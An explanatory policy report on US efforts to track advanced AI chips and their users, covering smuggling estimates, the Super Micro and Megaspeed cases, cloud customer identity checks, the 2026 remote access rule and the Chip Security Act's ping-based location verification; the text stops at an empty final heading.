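# Cloud customer checks, AI chip tracking and the privacy objections to them

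## Why does the United States want to know who uses AI chips and where they are?

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. These chips, mostly Nvidia designs, supply the computing power (compute) that developers need to train and run AI models. Smugglers still bring some into China, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad. US officials and legislators have therefore looked for ways to monitor who uses the chips and where they are. The main efforts are a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, a November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese firms, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

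Compute governance, the attempt to steer AI through control over chips and data centres, appeals to governments because chips are easier to track than models or training methods, which can cross borders over the internet almost effortlessly. Chips are physical objects that have to be made in one of a handful of factories, built into servers, shipped and kept powered, and officials can in principle count them at each step. American companies also design most of the AI chips sold abroad, as the researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chinese developers have depended on those designs. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that only two of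 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

The controls have changed several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips above certain technical limits, and a year later it tightened those limits. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. In April 2025 Commerce required a licence for the H20 too, but it relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

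The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It issues export licences and looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and inspections abroad. It has had little money for this work. Its budget was $191 million in June 2025, when CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice what the bureau spends each year on enforcing export controls.

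An inspector can confirm that a chip is in the right building without knowing whose work it is running. To identify the user, policymakers have borrowed a practice from banking called know-your-customer, or KYC. Laws against money laundering require a bank to establish who a customer really is before opening an account, because shell companies, which chip smugglers also use, can hide who owns the money. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 made identity checks a general duty for banks.

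### Two ways around the controls

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the buyer who will use it, and Feldgoise regards each sale as an opening for smugglers. In a Singapore case, prosecutors allege that Li Ming, a Chinese national, told an American supplier that he was buying servers for his own Singapore company, and that the servers then went to Malaysia and on to an unidentified third destination. His lawyers declined to comment, according to ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026), and the case continues.

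Diverting controlled chips to China is a crime under American law because the export rules still apply after the chips leave the United States. Anyone who sends one to China needs a licence, and conspiring to evade that requirement carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charge server buyers with defrauding their suppliers. China has no law against selling the restricted chips within the country.

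With remote access, a company in Shanghai rents time on servers in Malaysia, sends its software and data over the network, and gets back a trained model. Because no controlled item enters China, for years this usually required no licence. Providers did have to screen customers against sanctions lists and observe bans on particular end uses. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) described the practice as "generally permitted" within those limits. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for chips that serve Chinese-headquartered firms at scale. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes this as closing a loophole.

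### How many chips?

Tavenner cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its central estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a similar figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's central estimate in that unit is 660,000.

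Epoch AI compiled a dozen cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips in total. Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum, but Epoch AI calls its total neither a minimum nor a maximum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two cases, Super Micro with about 80,000 chips and Megaspeed with 50,000, account for more than four-fifths of the total.

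The amount of undetected smuggling is the bigger unknown. If a share *h* of all smuggling stays hidden, the total is the detected number divided by 1 − *h*. With 157,000 chips detected, a hidden share of 50% gives 314,000 chips, and a hidden share of 90% gives 1.57 million. Without Megaspeed, which nobody has charged with anything, the totals are 214,000 and 1.07 million. Epoch AI's model draws the detection rate from a wide range, 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. Epoch AI based that median partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a reasonable source but isn't direct evidence about chips.

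To check the result, Epoch AI also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the case list. The agreement is only weak support for the result, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

| Estimate of chips smuggled (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
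|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

These three estimates are also not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its seller-side calculation on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their orders, the error probably affects all three.

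The market evidence behind the models is plentiful but weak. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Traders have reasons to exaggerate what they can supply, and the same chip can appear in several listings. But Allen told the House science committee in *Written Testimony* that journalists at The Information found eight separate smuggling networks in 2024, and that each showed them evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

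None of these estimates includes rented chips, so even a perfect count of smuggled chips would understate how much American compute Chinese firms have been using.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest criminal case so far, which became public in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that they had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, and that the company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

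Press accounts usually put the scheme at $2.5 billion, which is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the company's orders went to China.

The alleged cover-up matters for the design of monitoring systems because it was meant to deceive auditors and inspectors. Prosecutors say the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by Super Micro's compliance staff, and later staged some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Allen had already described a version of the trick in 2025, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers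 that were no longer there.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. It has said that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme and that it is working with investigators.

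The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, is less clear, partly because it seems to involve both routes. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings summarised in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It joined Nvidia's partner programme in November 2023 after naming the Chinese technology group Alibaba as its anchor customer. People familiar with its operations told the Wall Street Journal that it installed servers in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba, which was legal. The newspaper also reported that some of those servers later went to a company in Shanghai, which would have been illegal.

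Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 chips is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites had catalogued about 86,000. The gap needs an explanation, but it does not show where the missing chips are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The size of Megaspeed's purchases is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported at least $4.6 billion of hardware up to November 2025, whereas a letter to Nvidia from senior Democrats on two committees, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), refers to nearly $12 billion by June 2025.

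Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illicit transfers (quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). It has since hired an American law firm to conduct a full census of its processors. But the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that BIS agents had visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and that the Justice Department had then taken the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

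Singapore is conducting its own inquiry. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over the suspected false declarations, but gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The ministry also complains that Super Micro, whose servers are relevant to the inquiry, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to American authorities for help with the company have produced little.

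Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 it still described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked". A few weeks later Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China and said the company had not known, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). He also told senators that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia and had blacklisted Megaspeed over suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

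### Are the controls worth enforcing?

The estimates give some support to doubts about the scale of smuggling. The CNAS range for 2024 starts at 10,000 chips, and smuggling supplied an estimated share of between about 1% and 40% of the compute China used to train models that year, with a median of 10%. Someone who discounts traders' boasts and unproven allegations can accept a figure near the low end without contradicting anything a court has established. A figure that low has become harder to defend for 2025, now that one participant in the Super Micro scheme has pleaded guilty.

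Other critics accept that smuggling is large but see it as a reason to doubt the chip restrictions. A 2025 article in Quartz argued that a thriving black market had made Washington's debate over them "largely academic". After Reuters revealed that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, treated the need for such tactics as a mark against the policy. This view has some merit, since Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling in 2025 to tighter controls, which gave buyers more reason to pay for illegal chips.

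Feldgoise answers that no enforcement system stops all smuggling, and that the realistic aim is to break up large rings and make the trade more expensive. Prices are a rough test of whether the controls raise costs. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would mean that Chinese buyers do pay more because of the controls. But CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely if China had a severe shortage at that time.

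Supporters of selling more chips openly argue that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The United States has already tried a version of this by allowing sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the decision helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and does not appear to have slowed China's drive to build its own chips. If they are right, the sales are not creating the promised dependence. Their finding also weakens the common complaint that export controls push China to make its own chips, since that effort seems to continue whether or not China can buy American ones.

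Supporters of enforcement can also point to China's small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's, which implies that China held only around 9% of the world's total, including smuggled chips. It is much harder to say how much the controls reduced China's share, because Beijing was turning away H20s that Nvidia was allowed to sell, and the 9% excludes compute that Chinese firms rented abroad.

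## What would the 2024 cloud rule have required, and what is in force now?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal for checks on foreign cloud customers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), started as a measure against hackers. Most of its details make more sense given that origin.

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to write rules against foreign hackers who rented American servers. These hackers could sign up quickly, attack, and move to another server before investigators caught up, and some foreign resellers kept no record of their customers' identities. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a concern about foreigners renting American servers to train AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The 2024 proposal carried out both orders. It would not have forbidden renting chips to Chinese companies, so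 a Chinese developer that gave its real name and passed the check could have kept renting them.

### Who would have had to check whom?

The proposal covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. BIS read this broadly to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. The duties fell on American providers and resellers, but not on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which commenters had asked BIS to leave out. If an American company ran its Malaysian data centre through a Malaysian subsidiary, that subsidiary would not have counted as a provider.

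Each provider would have had to write its own customer identification programme. In its explanation of the rule, BIS called for providers to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The regulation itself would have required at least these details only for foreign customers, but providers would still have had to learn enough about everyone to tell who was foreign, so Americans would have faced some questions too.

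The rule would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign "beneficial owners", defined as anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. Providers could have used documents or other methods, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer or owner was. BIS left national identification numbers out of the requirements because it considered them too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account. They would also have had to certify their programme to Commerce every year and report how many foreign accounts they had failed to verify.

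Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar programmes. The American provider would have had to supply a reseller's written programme within ten days if Commerce asked for it. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The part of the rule most relevant to AI governance would have required providers to report when a foreign customer used their servers to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and disclosed the training run. BIS left the technical threshold for a later notice. Biden's order had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 computing operations, on a cluster above a certain size, until Commerce chose its own.

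Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", banning or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person or for all customers from a country with a serious hacking problem. It would first have had to investigate and consult other departments. Providers that broke the rules would have risked civil penalties, or criminal ones if they did so knowingly.

### What would the checks have cost?

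BIS estimated the rule's cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low and high figures come from separate calculations, which use discount rates of 3% and 7% respectively for start-up costs. Using 7% for both raises the low figure to $276,633, but this makes little difference because the high figure is still more than 600 times larger.

| Annual cost to American providers (7% rate) | Low estimate | High estimate |
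|---|---|---|
| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the programmes | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Start-up costs, spread over ten years | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The low estimate starts from 25 core cloud providers and assumes that 20 of them would need a new programme and each open 100 relevant accounts a year. For the high estimate, BIS added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States and assumed 1,000 new accounts at each of the 1,837 firms. A check takes an operations manager about 20 minutes. At $118 an hour, including overheads, that comes to $39 per account.

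The high estimate almost certainly counts too many firms, since BIS thought that most of the telecommunications resellers did not sell cloud services. The number of accounts per firm looks far too low. BIS noted that four large providers dominate the market, and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year is very few for a global cloud company, especially when free trials count. A single provider with a million such accounts would pay $39 million at the official rate, more than half the high estimate for the whole industry's account checks. A company that size would presumably automate the checks and pay much less for each. The true total could still fall within the official range, but only if errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

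The estimate also counts only managers' and lawyers' time, leaving out software, foreign resellers' own costs and the work of rechecking existing customers. BIS received 21 comments when it first asked for views in 2021. Most of those that discussed costs expected the new duties to be a burden. Some warned that special measures would push foreign customers towards providers based elsewhere, a loss the estimate does not include. BIS also said that it lacked the data to value the benefits, so its analysis could not show whether the checks were worth their cost.

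### Would false identities have defeated the checks?

Some of the 2021 commenters thought identity checks would fail regardless of cost, because capable hackers know how to get around them. This seems right for the people the original order targeted. A hacker may need only a small server for a few days, and a stolen identity can be enough to get one. Shell companies are also a problem, because their registration papers can be genuine. The 25% ownership test was meant to address this, but the proposal relied partly on customers to tell the provider when they added new owners.

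Others wanted the government to set good security practices that providers could follow instead. BIS included a version of this in the proposal. A provider could ask for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a programme to detect and stop abuse, for example by watching for suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity and suspending accounts where necessary. This is probably the better approach for hacking, because it relies on account behaviour and would work even if a customer had a convincing false name. But Commerce would have decided who qualified, and exempt providers would still have had to report AI training.

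BIS also replied that records help investigators even when checks do not stop an attack. A customer who gives a false name still leaves payment details and IP addresses, and the two-year retention period gives the police time to request them.

The objection that customers can give false identities applies less to AI developers than to hackers. Training a large model can take thousands of chips for weeks or months, which means a large bill and usually a negotiated contract. A provider has much more reason to investigate a customer like that than someone on a free trial. A well-funded shell company could still pass the checks, but it would have to maintain its false identity for longer and under more scrutiny.

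### What happened to the proposal?

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, along with the most explicit instruction on foreign resellers. It left in place the January 2021 order, which Trump had signed. The proposed rule cites that order, not Biden's, in its statement of legal authority.

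The identity checks therefore kept their legal basis, and Commerce could return to them without new legislation. But American cloud companies have no duty to follow the rule, because it is only a proposal.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires know-your-customer checks, but only for chips exported to China and Macau under licence. The company that receives the chips must run "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The rule does not cover Chinese firms that rent chips in other countries.

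### The 2026 remote access rule

Renting computing power had stayed outside the export controls because of how BIS interpreted them. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and repeated this in 2014. Congress could change this by extending the export control statute to remote access, which is the purpose of the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

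The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips instead. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so the rule includes a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The Bureau decides applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many it approves.

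The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the 2026 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

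In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or avoids finding them out. A chip seller that never asks who will use a new data centre therefore cannot count on ignorance as a defence. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. A seller that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies is in a much better legal position, but the chips may still reach a Chinese customer.

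### How much compute is "significant"?

The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in the export rules. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, without the shortcut that doubles the advertised figure. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It would take roughly 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers, to reach the threshold, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

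This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to do 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in Biden's order. The 2026 rule thus covers much smaller customers than the AI reports in the 2024 proposal would have, at least under that stopgap figure. The 2026 rule also depends on the amount of compute supplied, so data centre operators don't have to work out whether a customer is training a model or running one.

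The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, so an operator cannot get under it simply by dividing chips between buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes linked sites as those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese firm might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but would work for smaller experiments or for serving a finished model to customers.

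It also matters whether a data centre has to add its Chinese customers' compute together. Ten unrelated customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though none comes near it alone. BIS refers in one passage to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

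Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model, and a provider that rents out whole machines may not see what customers run on them.

### Services that already existed

The rule still applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to companies that expect to keep buying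 American chips.

The legal status of past deals is in dispute. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about earlier data centres with Chinese customers as "significant but contestable". BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and points out that exporting advanced chips *for* a company headquartered in China already required a licence. One could try to stretch that wording to cover a data centre built abroad for a Chinese tenant. But the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave companies good grounds for believing that renting out compute was lawful, and a provider that relied on them has a reasonable complaint if officials now treat its old contracts as violations.

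A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption does not cover the remote access control, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

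### A Chinese firm renting in Malaysia

The 2024 proposal would not have applied to a Malaysian company that rents 2,000 H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia to a Chinese company. The Malaysian company is not an American provider, and because it rents out its own machines, it is not reselling an American service. It would have had no federal duty to check the customer's identity or report a training run.

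Under the 2026 rule, the same contract amounts to about 32 million TPP, well over the limit. If the chips have not yet arrived, the exporter needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because of who will use them. If they are already installed and the customer is new, the Malaysian owner needs the licence. With 500 chips, the remote access control would not apply if no other Chinese customers of the data centre counted towards the limit, but new chips would still need a licence to enter Malaysia.

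| A Chinese firm rents from | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company with 2,000 H100s of its own | No duty | Licence |
| A Malaysian company with 500 H100s of its own | No duty | Licence only for new chips entering Malaysia |
| A Malaysian reseller of an American company's cloud service | Identity check; report on large AI training | Licence if the servers are abroad and above the threshold |
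| An American company with servers in the United States | Identity check; report on large AI training | Apparently none |

The 2026 rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company that buys chips and installs them in Virginia does none of these, so a Chinese firm that rents them over the internet appears to fall outside the rule, however many it uses. The government would at least have learned about the largest training runs on such servers from the abandoned AI reports. Commerce could restore the identity checks under the 2021 order, but they would only identify the customer, not stop the rental.

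## How would chip tracking work, and would it catch smugglers?

A licence condition on a Malaysian data centre means little once the chips have left for Shenzhen. The Chip Security Act addresses this problem by making the Commerce Department require some way to check on advanced AI chips after export. At present BIS has "no reliable way" to know where they end up, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put it in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

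### Four versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored it in the House. The original text gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with export licences would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. They would not have had to look for such information.

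The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July, made compliance much easier. It extended the deadline to one year. Exporters would no longer have had to ensure that chips were "outfitted with" a security mechanism, only that they were "secured by" one. This matters because an audit can secure a chip in some sense, but nobody can outfit a chip with an audit. The redraft listed four acceptable kinds of mechanism:

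- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by American-headquartered companies that they still control their chips
- timing signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can establish location "with significant confidence"

In late August Huizenga prepared a similar version for that year's defence bill. It no longer required Commerce to study ways to check what work a chip is doing or ways to alter how smuggled chips function. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) also says it does not require Commerce to impose a kill switch or location hardware, though that clause does not forbid them. Commerce could have kept a record of each chip's location and current user. The drafters had not settled what exporters would need to supply for the record, and in a bracketed note they asked what the record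 was.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Huizenga said that it had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. The committee kept the one-year deadline and the choice of methods, but a mechanism now has to establish whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). A company could meet that test by showing that a chip is not in China, without showing exactly where it is.

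Supporters now hope to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export control measures aimed at China. The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman expected the final text in December. If the bill became law that month, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the main requirement.

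### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification relies on no signal being able to travel faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own unique secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

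Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the server for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. Even Hainan, the island in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China or on Hainan.

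A smuggler with a radio link could send replies faster than fibre allows, because signals travel about 50% faster through air. This weakens the result only slightly, since even at the full speed of light, a 5-millisecond reply means the chip is within 750 km.

| Reply time to Singapore | Farthest distance by fibre | Farthest distance at light speed | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
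| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A slow reply proves much less, because cables take indirect routes, networks get congested, and firewalls and busy machines add delays. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from the server, or in the building next door. The method can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. A late reply, or none at all, is a reason to investigate.

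Server placement also matters. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. A server farther south would give nearby chips more time to reply. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

Even a good result is imprecise. A circle of 500 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra, so a timing check might have missed the first leg of the journey that Singapore's prosecutors allege in the Li Ming case, from Singapore to Malaysia. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, acknowledges that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but says it is precise enough for export controls. That seems right if the aim is to keep chips out of China, especially under the March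 text.

The timing is hard to fake, so the weaker points are the secret key and the software that handles it. Someone who could make another machine pose as the chip would defeat the check, no matter how accurate the clock was. How well the method works against a well-funded smuggling ring depends mostly on the chip's security.

### Inspections, satellites and software

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five categories of tracking method in *Tracking AI Chips*, which their Georgetown research centre, CSET, published in September 2026. The categories are physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timing by ping, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

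They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings passed all four tests. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

Satellite positioning, which phones already use, relies on signals that are weak indoors, and data centres are large buildings full of metal and electronics. It also depends on those signals being genuine, and IAPS considers them easier to falsify than a measured delay. The main problem with inventory software is that the customer usually runs it. The software can help an honest company keep track of its chips, but a company that is diverting them has good reason to interfere with it.

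Physical inspections let a person look around, ask questions and notice that a supposedly busy data centre is barely using any electricity. Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If smugglers had replaced one chip in twenty with a replica, an inspector who tested 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95^60). This works only if the inspector chooses the chips and checks that they are real. Reading the labels is not enough, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed.

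Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also criticises the bill for requiring "periodic" audits, which a data centre could anticipate, moving incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification. The criticism is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem by providing for surprise visits in its regulations, since "periodic" does not rule them out. However, a company could lobby Commerce for a predictable annual audit, which the definition she quotes would also allow.

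### What would it cost?

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections. This is plausible because each inspection requires someone to travel, while one more ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running. CSET also expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies export more chips.

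The scenarios all share one model's structure, so having many of them adds limited support. If the model overestimates how often pings expose a diverted chip, running it more times won't correct the error. Still, pings would have to be far less effective than the researchers assumed for the ranking to reverse in every scenario.

CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or about half a percent of BIS's 2025 budget. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different things. A few servers are cheap, but someone also has to keep track of where every chip belongs, protect the system from attack and follow up suspicious results.

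Following up on missed reports could become the largest expense. If a million chips had to report each month and 1% missed a report for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 cases to check. They could check groups first, since a thousand chips from one shipment that stop reporting together are much more suspicious than a thousand scattered faults. But BIS would still need inspectors, which is why CSET recommends using inspections alongside pings.

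CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method at first, so that industry can test several before BIS decides whether to mandate one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise each seller could plausibly say that the chip was now someone else's responsibility. CSET prefers to have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

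The researchers support location verification with reservations. They conclude that it would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise says the added costs might deter some smuggling, though nobody can know how much.

### Is the technology ready?

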